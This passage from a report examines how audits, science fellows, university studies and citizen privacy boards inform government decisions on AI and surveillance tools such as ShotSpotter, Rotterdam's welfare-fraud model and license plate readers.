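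Hecke's local news site, CWB Chicago, is critical of the mayor. It found 95 shooting victims in those areas who appeared to wait a long time for help, and it reports that 61 percent of them died, compared with about 21 percent of all people shot in the city this year. But the site was looking for victims whom nobody had found quickly, and reporters are most likely to hear about those who died. The comparison doesn't show how many the sensors would have saved.

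Nine companies bid to replace ShotSpotter, and the city had finished its technical evaluations by the fall of 2025. In October 2026, just before a council hearing on the delay, the administration instead announced a pilot in six police districts, all of which had previously had ShotSpotter. No one from the administration attended the hearing.

In November, Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum question on resuming gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). A poll found similar support, but most people also worried about unjustified arrests and false reports (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). On November 18, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

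Chicago used ShotSpotter for years and still could not tell whether it worked. If the city does run a pilot, the inspector general's report is a good guide to what to record. Officers would need to enter the full event number for every stop, and note when an alert led them to a wounded person nobody had called about. University researchers measured a pilot of the same technology in Durham, North Carolina.

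### Auditing the rules instead of the product

Some audits examine how a government manages a whole class of technology, as San Francisco's did with its surveillance ordinance. The New York State Comptroller, whose office is separate from the city's, did this for AI in New York City in *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023). The auditors looked at the police, the school system, the buildings department and the children's services agency.

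The auditors found that the city had no effective system for governing AI. Agencies had to report some of their AI tools once a year, but no rules covered how they could use these tools. The city created a position to oversee algorithms in 2019 but then let the effort lapse, leaving each agency to make its own arrangements. The police used facial recognition but had not reviewed the federal government's accuracy tests or decided how accurate the software needed to be. A council member would not have learned from a police report on facial recognition that the department had no accuracy standard.

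In October 2023, eight months after the audit, the city published an AI plan that promised common rules and guidance for its agencies. The audit had asked for much the same thing, but it may not have prompted the plan, because ChatGPT had also come out by then and governments that had not been audited were writing AI plans too.

The state comptroller's office has since turned to other AI rules. In April 2025 it published an audit of state agencies, which found that central guidance on AI was inadequate. In December 2025 it reported on a New York City law that requires employers to have their automated hiring tools checked for bias. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. The tools belonged to private employers, but the auditors' method of repeating the responsible agency's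 own check would also work on systems that a government buys.

### Rotterdam's court of audit

Under Dutch law, the elected council appoints the members of a city's court of audit for six years, and they can see the municipality's files and publish what they find.

In April 2021 Rotterdam's court of audit reported to the council on the city's use of algorithms. One of them scored people on welfare by their estimated risk of fraud or error, and the city used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. The consulting company Accenture had built the original version. The auditors warned that the data behind the scores could produce biased results, since facts such as a person's command of Dutch can indicate an immigrant background. They also found too little coordination between the developers and users of the city's algorithms, and criticized the city for not evaluating whether the algorithms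 did better than people.

That last criticism is useful to any council because answering it doesn't require the vendor's secrets. Rotterdam could have investigated some recipients picked by its staff and some picked at random, then compared how many cases of fraud each method found. A vendor's accuracy rate can't replace that comparison.

The city stopped using the model later in 2021. In January of that year the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal gave any city scoring its residents for fraud a reason to stop, besides any audit. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained Rotterdam's model, ran it themselves and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

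Rotterdam comes closest to the third level of effect, a changed vote. The city decided to stop using its model, though the benefits scandal may have been enough to cause that decision. In Chicago, the mayor ended the contract against the wishes of most of the council. In New York, the audit came out six months before the contract expired, and the police still renewed it. Each report reached the people making the decision, or was at least public before they made it. None of the auditors later measured whether residents were better off.

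## What do scientists placed in statehouses contribute?

Science fellows can advise legislators while they are still writing bills, whereas public auditors usually report after a government has bought an AI system. The fellows are scientists, engineers or doctors, most with a doctorate, who spend a year or two in a legislator's office, on a committee's staff or in a central research office. A nonprofit or university recruits them, and philanthropy usually pays them.

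Only about 4 percent of state legislators have training in science, health care or engineering, according to *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* in Issues in Science and Technology. In West Virginia, fewer than 350 employees, including session-only staff, serve 134 legislators. House speaker Roger Hanshaw says voters are often surprised to learn that the legislature has no experts on subjects such as virology or radioactive material.

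The National Conference of State Legislatures' *State Science Policy Fellowship Programs* (2024) lists 11 programs, lasting from two months to two years. Indiana and North Carolina place fellows only in the executive branch, where they may advise the agency that is buying an AI system. None of the 11 places fellows with a city council.

### California's fellows

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit founded in 1988 at the legislature's request, started the first state program in 2009. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation put together a group of donors and provided a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million. Five people, four of whom have worked for CCST or sat on its board, tell the program's history in Issues in Science and Technology (2025). At first, some legislators said they didn't want scientists telling them what to do.

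CCST also picked fellows by the wrong criteria at first. It looked mainly at publications and ran interviews like oral exams, and a few of the excellent scientists it chose struggled to work quickly with little information. It now judges applicants on five qualities ranked by importance, with scientific and technical ability last, after leadership, communication, commitment and ability to benefit from the year. Fellows train for a month before they start.

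Each cohort had 10 fellows until 2019, when the program expanded to 15 and began placing several in the executive branch. A total of 172 people had taken part by 2025. About 36 percent of the alumni, or roughly 60 people, were working in California state government in 2024.

Free staff from a foundation could count as a gift to a politician. Under California law, a fellow's services are not a gift to a legislator if a legislative rules committee has authorized them and the program meets certain requirements, according to a bill summary on LegiPlex.

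A fellow on a committee does much the same work as the permanent consultants. In the California Council on Science and Technology's *CCST Science Fellows in Training*, one fellow explains that analyzing a bill means working out what it does, what its author wants it to do, and how it changes current law. The fellow talks to the author's office and to interested groups, and members get the analysis to help them decide how to vote.

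### Missouri's science notes

Missouri's 197 legislators meet from January to May and go back to their other jobs. They can serve no more than eight years in each chamber. They have an average of 2.2 staff members each, counting partisan and nonpartisan employees, and their staff are usually too busy answering constituents' questions to do much research. In a 2019 survey, legislators said they gathered evidence mostly from colleagues, lobbyists and quick web searches.

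Three doctoral students began planning Missouri's MOST Policy Initiative in 2016, and it sent out its first five fellows in September 2020. Whitley and Owen (2022), who have both run the program, describe it in *How Missouri's Legislators Got Their "Science Notes"*. The fellows report to MOST rather than to a legislator because lawmakers said this would make them more credible. To avoid counting as a lobbyist, the state ethics commission advised, MOST should give lawmakers only information they had requested and make all of it public.

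Every science note starts with a question from a legislator, and MOST often follows up to clarify it. A fellow then surveys the research and writes a short note with links to the sources. Three people check it for bias and clarity before MOST posts it online. The note sets out trade-offs and never recommends a policy. On large livestock feedlots, for instance, it would cover both the waste they produce and the money they save.

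Lawmakers mostly use the notes to prepare committee testimony and to talk to colleagues. During the session they often have only 24 to 48 hours to read one, so MOST has made them shorter. Fellows also testify in person to provide information, but never for or against a bill.

In its first two years, MOST published 194 notes for 85 legislators, about 43 percent of the legislature. The number of legislators who came back with another request rose from 14 in the first year to 36 in the second, and appearances at hearings rose from 8 to 19.

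The notes do well on three of the four tests of independence. No vendor commissions them, MOST chooses who writes them, and anyone can read them. They fall short on access, because fellows summarize published research and don't examine vendors' software. That hardly matters for a bill on feedlots, which researchers have studied for years. But if a legislator asked about one company's gun detection software, the fellow might find that nobody independent had tested it.

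### Colorado, West Virginia and Pennsylvania

The National Conference of State Legislatures has helped the model spread. In 2023 and 2024 it awarded planning grants of $100,000 to groups in nine states, including Colorado, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. West Virginia's fellows, like Missouri's, answer legislators' requests with notes.

Colorado placed four fellows inside Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan research office, ahead of the 2026 session. The Institute for Science & Policy's *New Fellowship Brings a Nonpartisan Science Bench to the Colorado Legislature* (2025) quotes the Senate president, James Coleman, saying that members don't have enough staff for this work. The fellows had about three months to learn the job before the session began in January. Over the next 120 days, lawmakers introduced 714 pieces of legislation and passed 501, and the fellows produced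 more than 21 publications. The institute's *That's a Wrap! STPP Fellowship's First Legislative Session Ends* (2026) reports that all four fellows worked with permanent staff on a memo about how data centers affect energy costs, public health and the environment.

Colorado publishes less of its fellows' advice than Missouri does. Legislators' requests to the fellows are confidential, though some memos appear on the legislature's website, according to the Institute for Science & Policy's *Inside the First 100 Days of the Colorado STPP Fellowship*. Confidentiality lets a legislator admit to not understanding a bill, but it may also keep a vendor from finding out what a fellow said and disputing it.

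Pennsylvania has started smaller. Penn State's *2026-2027 Pennsylvania Legislative Science and Technology Policy Fellowship* advertises for one fellow to join the House Health Committee's staff for 12 months from September.

In October 2025, TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, brought people from 13 states to Washington for a two-day meeting on adding technology specialists to state fellowship programs. Colorado, Pennsylvania and West Virginia took part. The group discussed recruitment, shared services and budgets, and named fundraising as the biggest challenge.

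### How many fellows work on AI?

Very few fellows have AI as their assignment. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, using a broader definition than the 11-program list, counts programs in 21 states, with 120 fellows serving in 2024. Since 2025, two legislatures have announced a fellow whose job is AI policy:

- Connecticut placed Stephen Nichols, an engineer, with state senator James Maroney in May 2025.
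- Colorado made Dhivahari Vivek its AI and technology fellow that fall. She has a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in public policy.

Some other fellows work on subjects close to AI. The California State Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection handles many AI bills, and its *Committee Staff* lists a fellow among five staff members. In New York, a fellow with a doctorate in computer science joined the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee in 2025, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Second cohort of Science Policy Fellows will serve in key advisory* (2025). More fellows may advise on AI than these announcements show, since those hired for health or energy may also get questions about it.

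Michigan's new program was meant to place scientists in the legislature's nonpartisan service bureau (Ford School of Public Policy, *STPP*, 2026). But the AI post it advertised in July 2026 is at the state's environment department (Arizona State University, *Michigan Science, Technology, and Public Policy Fellowship Seeks AI Expert*, 2026). An AI expert there will help an agency that may buy AI systems, not the lawmakers who oversee that agency.

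### Connecticut's AI law

Connecticut is the clearest case of a fellow working on AI legislation. The fellow, Stephen Nichols, spent nearly twenty years in industry, mostly at elevator companies, and is a named inventor on more than forty patents. The Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering's *Stephen R. Nichols named CASE* (2025) quotes Senator Maroney, the state's leading legislator on AI, saying that Nichols's experience with systems that must follow privacy rules would prove "invaluable as we craft legislation". Maroney, who had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its model bill, now had a technical adviser who did not work for an AI vendor.

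In June 2026 Governor Ned Lamont announced that he had signed a law covering chatbots, automated hiring tools and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, among other things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the law has 39 sections, which take effect in stages until January 2028.

It is unclear how much of this came from Nichols. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) credits the text to the governor, the attorney general and Maroney. Connecticut had also been debating AI rules for several years before Nichols arrived. A fellow who does the job well may leave little evidence of it, since the senator gets the credit. Someone would have to compare the drafts with Nichols's memos to show the second level of effect, that advice changed the terms.

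### What the evaluations measured

California's program has the most thorough evaluations. As a condition of the Moore Foundation's grant, CCST hired outside consultants to review the program regularly during its first decade. The consultants tried to find out whether fellows' technical advice had led legislators to approve, improve or reject bills. They interviewed fellows, legislative staff and the program's committees, read its files, and watched selection interviews.

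In a survey after that decade, 89 percent of 67 former fellows said the office they worked in had changed course after they pointed out a mistaken technical interpretation, and 56 percent said this happened every week or month.

These figures are the best evidence that fellows affect decisions, but they are self-reported. "Changed course" could mean dropping a bill or correcting a sentence in a speech. Nobody knows how often permanent staff would have caught the same mistake. CCST's history also says that fellows often stop bad bills by exposing misleading information. That may be their most useful work, but a bill that a member decides not to introduce usually leaves no public record.

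Other evidence mostly shows that people value the programs. MOST surveys legislators about whether its notes meet their needs, and the growth in repeat requests suggests that many do. Colorado's research office supported a second year for its fellows, and all four accepted. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* reports that legislatures or state agencies hired more than half the alumni of existing programs. Jonathan Kaye, a co-author, is a program director at the Moore Foundation, which pays for many of the programs. Being hired is a good sign that the fellows were competent and well liked, but it is weak evidence that the laws got better.

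None of these evaluations compared offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't. The closest evidence is a trial in Congress by Crowley and colleagues, in which a closer relationship with researchers led to more research language in bills but did not make research more useful for specific decisions. Fellows in every state receive more requests than they can handle, so a state program could run its own trial. MOST could choose by lottery which requests to answer, then compare how the bills changed. However, turning legislators away at random might make them trust the program less.

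### Objections to the model

One objection is that fellows leave just as they become useful. A one-year fellow spends the first weeks in training and may leave before an agency has used the system they advised on. Programs have responded with longer terms. New York's fellowships run for two years, and Colorado's four fellows will stay until September 2027. Some fellows also move into permanent jobs. Landon Klein, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, went from a fellowship with the California Assembly's Judiciary Committee to a job as senior consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, analyzing bills on AI and surveillance (Family Online Safety Institute's *Landon Klein*). A state with few openings for legislative staff would keep fewer of its fellows.

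Reliance on donors is harder to fix. Whitley and Owen write that foundations typically fund one or two fellows for one or two years, so MOST can't predict its capacity more than two years ahead. Some funders also want quick results, such as changed votes, but a program that promised those would be lobbying.

California solved most of this problem with public money. The state gave CCST $11.5 million in 2019 and $10 million in each of 2022 and 2023, which let it reach its goal of a $30 million endowment. At a typical payout of 4 percent a year, the endowment yields $1.2 million, or $120,000 for each of the 10 fellows it is meant to support. The other five to seven still depend mainly on philanthropy. According to CCST's history, the state had a budget surplus at the time and needed to spend it on one-time items. A state with a tight budget would struggle to copy this.

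Some of the donors made their money in technology. Gordon Moore co-founded the chipmaker Intel. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, founded with his wife, was an early funder of MOST. In 2025 CCST and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, launched an AI course for California's legislative staff (Omidyar Network, *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to support California policymakers*, 2025). These ties raise the most concern in Zuckerberg's case, because Meta makes AI models that state bills would regulate.

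Connecticut's program bars funders from any role in choosing, placing or evaluating fellows, according to the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering's *CASE & Connecticut General Assembly Fellowship Call for Applications* (2026). At CCST, a committee of science policy experts from around the country selects fellows. These arrangements keep a donor from picking the adviser, but a donor can still decline to renew a grant after advice it dislikes. Missouri publishes every note, which gives some protection because readers can check notes on social media or AI for signs of favoritism.

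The last objection, that most fellows are not AI specialists, is weaker than it sounds. CCST expects its fellows to cover subjects outside their fields, and a soil ecologist in Colorado worked on the data center memo. A neuroscientist knows enough statistics to question a vendor's accuracy rate, and an engineer like Nichols can tell a senator how companies build and document complex systems. But Connecticut would need someone who can run a hiring tool to find out whether it treats applicants fairly.

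## What can university researchers and law clinics do for lawmakers?

Some university researchers could test whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but lawmakers more often get other kinds of help from universities. Law students draft policies, economists study systems a city already uses, and policy schools try to predict the effects of new technologies. Some computer scientists have begun to analyze bills. These services differ in who chooses the question and how long the answer takes, and few can be completed in the five weeks that the council in the rent-assistance example had.

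### A law clinic in Oakland

In a law clinic, students supervised by a faculty lawyer do free legal work for real clients. The client brings the question, and the work usually has to fit into a semester of about 15 weeks.

The Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, worked for Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, which reviews surveillance technology before the city council votes on it. The clinic drafted privacy principles for every city department and a longer guide to applying them, both of which appear in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2019) for May 2. In one footnote, the students say they last checked a web page on April 26, so they were still working less than a week before the meeting, near the end of the spring semester.

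One of the seven principles limits departments to the personal information they need for a specific purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Another allows them to share information with vendors only when necessary. In one of the guide's invented cases, the transportation department wants license plate readers on its vehicles to enforce parking rules. Because some neighborhoods worry about constant scanning, it switches the cameras on only where parking violations occur and has the city's Department of Race and Equity audit the data. A council member who has read that case can ask a real department to do the same without knowing how the cameras work.

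The clinic wrote that its cases illustrate how departments should think and don't dictate the result. Two departments could therefore follow the principles and reach opposite decisions, which makes the principles' effect hard to trace. CityLab (2019) reported that the principles still needed the city's approval. The clinic had 15 minutes on the agenda, and a police camera policy had an hour. The agenda also included a ban on facial recognition proposed by two commissioners.

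Two of the clinic's students, Tyler Takemoto and Ari Chivukula, also wrote a white paper comparing surveillance ordinances around the country and found many weaker than Oakland's. Unlike Oakland, New York City and Grand Rapids, Michigan, did not let residents sue over violations, and most cities gave police wide latitude in emergencies. *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how hard it is to define surveillance technology broadly enough to cover future tools but narrowly enough to enforce.

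Comparing laws suits students well because every ordinance is public and no vendor can refuse access. The resulting advice may not be published, since a clinic owes its client confidentiality, as a law firm does, and the client usually decides who sees the work. Oakland's commission included its clinic's work in a public agenda.

### Duke's study of gunshot detection in Durham

Evaluating a system in use takes much longer than a semester. Durham, North Carolina, ran ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire, in a three-square-mile area for a year starting December 15, 2022. Six months earlier, Axios' *Durham to test whether ShotSpotter can reduce shootings* (2022) reported that the city planned to work with Duke University. The police department arranged the study with Duke Law School's Wilson Center for Science and Justice, which did it for free, according to Axios' *How ShotSpotter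 did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024).

*Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) analyzed 1,447 reports of gunfire in the area. Police records showed how each report arrived and whether officers confirmed a shooting.

| How police heard of it | Reports | Confirmed shootings | Share confirmed | Shootings with someone wounded or killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
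| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% | 2 |
| 911 call only | 408 | 113 | 28% | 26 |
| Both | 214 | 96 | 45% | 24 |

ShotSpotter more than doubled the number of reports, but officers found no evidence of a shooting after 91 percent of the extra reports. Officers collected evidence such as shell casings at 71 of the 73 confirmed shootings that nobody had called in, and those 73 shootings led to six arrests connected to the gunfire. Durham paid $225,425 for the year, including the link to its dispatch software, or about $3,100 for each of the 73 shootings, not counting officers' time.

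The system did worse on the most serious cases. Residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 shootings in which someone was hit, while ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26. The company doesn't promise to detect shots indoors or in vehicles, which explains part of the gap. But Cook and Soliman attributed eight of the missed shootings, which had 14 victims, to equipment failures or mistakes by the company's reviewers.

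Cook and Soliman needed a comparison group to measure response times, because police raised the priority of gunshot reports citywide on the day the pilot began, and officers got faster everywhere. In the pilot area, the median time from a 911 call to an officer's arrival fell by 130 seconds compared with 2022. In the rest of the city it fell by 56 seconds. Cook and Soliman credited ShotSpotter with the difference of 74 seconds, not the full 130 that a vendor could have claimed from a simple before-and-after comparison.

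The faster arrivals did not lead to more arrests, evidence or witnesses in cases where someone had also called 911. The researchers could not tell whether gun violence fell. They also could not estimate how often the system mistook other noises for gunfire, the same gap that public auditors found in Chicago and New York.

The study passes the payment and publication tests. It fails the choice test because the police department wanted the technology and arranged the evaluation. It only partly passes the access test because the researchers had detailed police records but did not test the software.

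### How the council used it

In December 2023, Durham's council voted 4 to 2 against a three-month extension that would have kept the ShotSpotter sensors on while Duke completed its analysis. Mark-Anthony Middleton, one of the two in favor, said the council should see the data before deciding, according to INDY Week's *Durham Council Opts Out of ShotSpotter for Now*.

The report put the question back on the agenda. Duke's researchers presented it on February 22, 2024, and on March 4 the council rejected a new contract, again by 4 to 2, with Middleton and Mayor Leonardo Williams again in favor. Council member DeDreana Freeman, who had supported the original pilot, was absent, but her vote could not have changed the outcome.

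Council members used the findings. The 9th Street Journal's *Council shoots down ShotSpotter — again* (2024) reports that Chelsea Cook, a newly appointed member, pointed out that ShotSpotter alone had detected only two shootings in which someone was wounded. Her figure was correct, though ShotSpotter alone also detected 71 other confirmed shootings. Nate Baker cited the report's data, Carl Rist found the results inconclusive, and all three voted no.

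Javiera Caballero, the fourth no vote, had also opposed the system in 2019 and 2022. "I will not argue the data," she said, according to INDY Week's *Durham Council Votes No on ShotSpotter Contract Extension*. She read a 2019 statement in which the company called its product a critical part of reducing gun violence. Middleton now argued that nobody had ever promised a reduction, only a faster response. Almost all the residents who spoke opposed the contract, many because they wanted the money spent on other services.

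Duke delivered the study to members 11 days before the second vote, but there is no sign that it changed the result. Duke had also arranged the work before the sensors went live, and the police kept good records, so a council will rarely get better conditions. The remaining disagreement was over what the city should buy and how much policing East Durham should have, which response times can't settle.

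Duke did look into the policing question. *ShotSpotter in Durham, NC*, by Kelly, Weis Gammell and Bass-Patel, reports on focus groups and interviews with 30 residents of the pilot area. These residents generally had not noticed the over-policing that other cities experienced. That finding supports the technology, or at least the way Durham's police used it, but most residents at the public hearing still spoke against ShotSpotter.

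Philip Cook, the Duke study's lead author, told the student newspaper that he had decided to inform the council, not advise it (The Chronicle, *Duke study presented before ShotSpotter shutdown vote shows mixed results*, 2024). This kept him from looking like an ally of either side. The report still suggested that, if the council kept the system, police send one patrol car instead of two to alerts of only one or two shots without a 911 call.

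### Fayetteville asks a year later

Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, began using ShotSpotter in September 2023. Its council asked for an evaluation only when it renewed the contract a year later, according to CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville*. The city hired the same Duke center, and the report came out in August 2025, weeks before the next renewal.

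Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, had 18 months of data but could not compare the outcomes of ShotSpotter alerts with those of incidents reported only by 911, as the Durham study had done. Police policy detailed how officers should record what they found after an alert but had no such procedure for 911 calls about gunfire, and the researchers received no outcomes for the 911-only incidents. The data also had no field for whether an alert was confirmed, so the researchers had to estimate this from evidence such as shell casings.

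In September 2025 the council voted 8 to 2 to renew for a year at $220,500. CityView (2025) reported that only about a quarter of the alerts without a 911 call could be linked to gunfire. Mario Benavente, who voted no, objected that the city was assuming loud noises were shots. The council then voted 9 to 1 for his proposal that the city manager also count the alerts where officers found nothing or the evidence was inconclusive. One member had said she would support another year if the data became available.

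The study made a modest change in terms, the second level of effect, by changing what Fayetteville would measure. If the council had written those measurements into its first contract, it would have had them two years earlier. In June 2026 members were debating a three-year, $675,000 renewal, and some still objected to the lack of conclusive evidence, according to Govly's *Regular City Council Meeting* (2026).

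The vendor's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* also makes use of the report, presenting it as confirmation that SoundThinking's product works as designed. Gettleman and Kendall did find faster responses, but they also found that alerts without a 911 call produced comparatively little evidence and few victims. Like Cook and Soliman, they declined to make a recommendation, so each side can quote the findings it prefers.

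### Michigan's forecast for schools

University researchers can assess a technology before it is widely adopted. The University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy program chose to study facial recognition in schools because few schools used it yet. *Cameras in the Classroom* (Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) presented the results that August. Its four authors were a recent graduate, a master's student, the program's manager and its director, Shobita Parthasarathy.

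*Cameras in the Classroom*, a 2020 University of Michigan report on facial recognition in schools, examined similar older technologies because few schools had used facial recognition yet. British secondary schools installed security cameras to keep students safe but then used them mostly to monitor behavior, so the report expected schools to find new uses for facial recognition too. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, reads fingerprints and eyes, and people whose fingerprints or eyes are damaged have had trouble getting food rations. The report concluded that software that reads some students' faces badly could similarly mark them absent or stop them from paying for lunch.

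They predicted that the technology would worsen racism, make surveillance seem normal, narrow the definition of an acceptable student, turn students' data into a commodity and build inaccuracy into school routines. They recommended that schools not use it. For schools that went ahead, they listed questions to ask the companies.

An argument by analogy stays relevant longer than a measured error rate, which can change as the technology improves. The industry representative who criticized New York's study said the gap in error rates was mostly solved, but the Michigan team had already argued that perfect accuracy might make the cameras even more damaging in the ways its report described. Arguing by analogy depends heavily on which comparisons the researchers pick, though. The Michigan team's comparisons included stop-and-frisk policing and airport security, and someone who started with technologies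 that people feared and then accepted might have predicted less harm.

Advocates used the report immediately. Fight for the Future's *Major new study calls for a ban on facial recognition in schools* (2020) urged lawmakers to act quickly. The group had already been campaigning for a ban for more than a year.

The best evidence that officials used the report is from 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Facial Recognition in Schools*, New York's technology office cited it in a study that year, including the finding about British cameras. The university's page also says the legislature banned the technology in response to the state's study, but the education commissioner issued that ban. The legislature had passed its moratorium in 2020. The Michigan report supplied part of the case for the ban, a smaller effect than the university describes.

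### Reading 1,804 bills by computer

Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used computer analysis to study legislation on AI and automated decisions. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress. The researchers searched for terms such as "facial recognition" and filtered out bills that mentioned them only in passing. About 30 percent of the bills would set up task forces.

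Part of the analysis compared each bill's wording with two model bills, one from Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. Bills resembling Workday's were much rarer in 2025 than in 2024. A few bills each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 in Congress.

Pham and colleagues also looked for circular definitions. They drew each defined term as a point, with arrows to the other defined terms used in its definition. If the arrows lead back to where they started, the terms depend on one another. Suppose a bill defines a "deployer" as a company that uses a "covered system", and a covered system as software that a deployer uses. A company could argue that it is not a deployer because its software isn't covered, and that its software isn't covered because it is not a deployer. The researchers found a loop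 of three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act. They note that some loops need only a small clarification, while others could become loopholes.

A legislative office with no technical analyst could use both methods, and staff can check the results by reading the text. But the researchers left out budget bills, which can include rules on AI. Kansas, for example, put its conditions for gun detection software into a bill that also funded schools. The researchers also kept only the latest version of each bill, so they missed any language that legislators copied and later removed.

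### Semesters, access and money

Cities can partly work around the academic calendar. A clinic can't review a contract that reaches the council in July, but a city can ask in January for principles or a list of questions that will apply to any contract. An evaluation takes a year or more, so the calendar matters less. Durham's experience suggests arranging the study before the pilot starts and setting the contract to end a few months after the results are due. Otherwise council members must vote without the findings or pay to extend the contract until they arrive.

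Lack of access is a more serious problem. Neither Duke study could determine how often ShotSpotter was wrong, because most alerts remained unconfirmed. Better police records would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it. A stronger test would be to make known types of noise at known times and places and record which ones set off alerts. This wouldn't require the company's code, though it would need the city's cooperation and money.

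Researchers have suggested ways for governments to evaluate a vendor's tool before buying it. In a letter to the federal government, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh (2024) described a city that bought a translation tool after the vendor assured the city that it worked in Vietnamese, but it performed poorly in the dialect residents spoke. The team advised agencies to ask what data a vendor had tested on, who the data came from, and how those people differed from the public the agency serves. They also described cities that pay vendors for short trials before committing to a full contract.

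The same letter describes a problem that a council member noticed without expert help. A vendor had graded one city's streets to help decide which to repair with bond money, and the council member saw that the grades favored some of the wealthiest districts. The city then learned that an AI model had produced the grades. Nobody had thought of the contract as buying AI because it was for a professional service.

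Funding can bias academic work in either direction. The ACLU, which lobbies on AI bills, paid for the bill analysis. Its partners at Brown partly addressed this concern by describing how they chose the bills and taking them from an open database, so an industry group could repeat the work with other model bills. They also reported that the loop of definitions appeared in a bill very similar to a civil rights group's model, which a biased author might have left out. Industry funding can be harder to spot because it may support a professorship or a center instead of a single study. One signer of the Carnegie Mellon letter holds a post named for the law firm K&L Gates. The letter recommended tougher disclosure duties for vendors, so it doesn't obviously favor them, but a council should ask who funds the researchers as well as who funded the study.

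Coverage is the hardest of these problems to solve. Durham had a leading university in town, and Fayetteville could pay that university for a study. Other cities can borrow the results, as the City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* did with Durham's, but results can differ between cities. In Durham, 9 percent of alerts without a 911 call were confirmed as shootings, compared with about a quarter in Fayetteville. Part of that gap may come from the counting methods, since the Durham study relied on police incident reports and the Fayetteville study on an estimate. A third city could not tell from the two studies which figure to expect.

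## Do citizen privacy boards change council decisions?

Durham's council had an independent study because its police department arranged one before the pilot began. A citizen privacy board makes such advice routine. In cities that have one, a surveillance ordinance usually requires the council to hear from the board before it votes on cameras, sensors or software that track people. One of the best-known boards is Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, for which Berkeley's law clinic drafted privacy principles.

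Councils don't have to follow their privacy boards' advice. In late 2025 the boards in Oakland and San Diego objected to their police departments' plans for Flock license plate readers, but both councils kept the cameras. San Diego's council reversed its decision a year later, after a scandal that the board had not foreseen in its advice.

### The steps in a surveillance ordinance

San Francisco's ordinance became law in June 2019. An audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), sets out the original steps for a new purchase:

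1. The department that wants the technology writes an impact report on how it will use the technology, what data it will gather and how that could affect residents.
2. City staff use the impact report to draft a use policy.
3. An advisory body reviews the draft and recommends that the council adopt it, change it or turn it down.
4. The city posts both documents online at least 30 days before the council considers them. Members adopt the policy if they find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil liberties.
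5. Every year, the department reports how it used the technology, what data it collected and whether it worked.

Each annual report gives a council a chance to change its mind. One 2026 City of Oakland agenda item, *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports*, called for members to decide whether the city should keep using each of eight police technologies.

San Francisco's law has two large exceptions. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, a department can use a technology for up to seven days without a policy, and has 60 days to report it. A department can also keep using any technology it already had in 2019 until the council votes on a policy for it, so it can continue indefinitely if it never submits one.

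Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine volunteer seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor. Its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September 4 lists two seats as vacant. Under the city's ordinance, a person can qualify for a seat as a privacy lawyer or activist, an accountant, a police officer who has worked with surveillance equipment, an advocate of open government, or a computer security professional. Of these, only computer security professionals need much technical training. People with a financial interest in a company that sells surveillance equipment cannot serve.

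A citizen privacy board does well on three of the four tests of independence. No vendor pays its members, elected officials choose them, and they meet and vote in public. The board is weakest on access, because its members mostly read what the police and the vendor give them.

### How license plate readers work

The software in a license plate reader converts each photographed plate into text and stores it with the time and place. It can check each plate against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alert officers at once. Officers can also search the stored records to see where a car has been.

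Most of the dispute is about the stored records, because nearly all of them concern people nobody suspects of anything. Oakland's cameras captured about 638 million plates in 2025, according to the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). With about 290 cameras, that is roughly 6,000 plates per camera per day.

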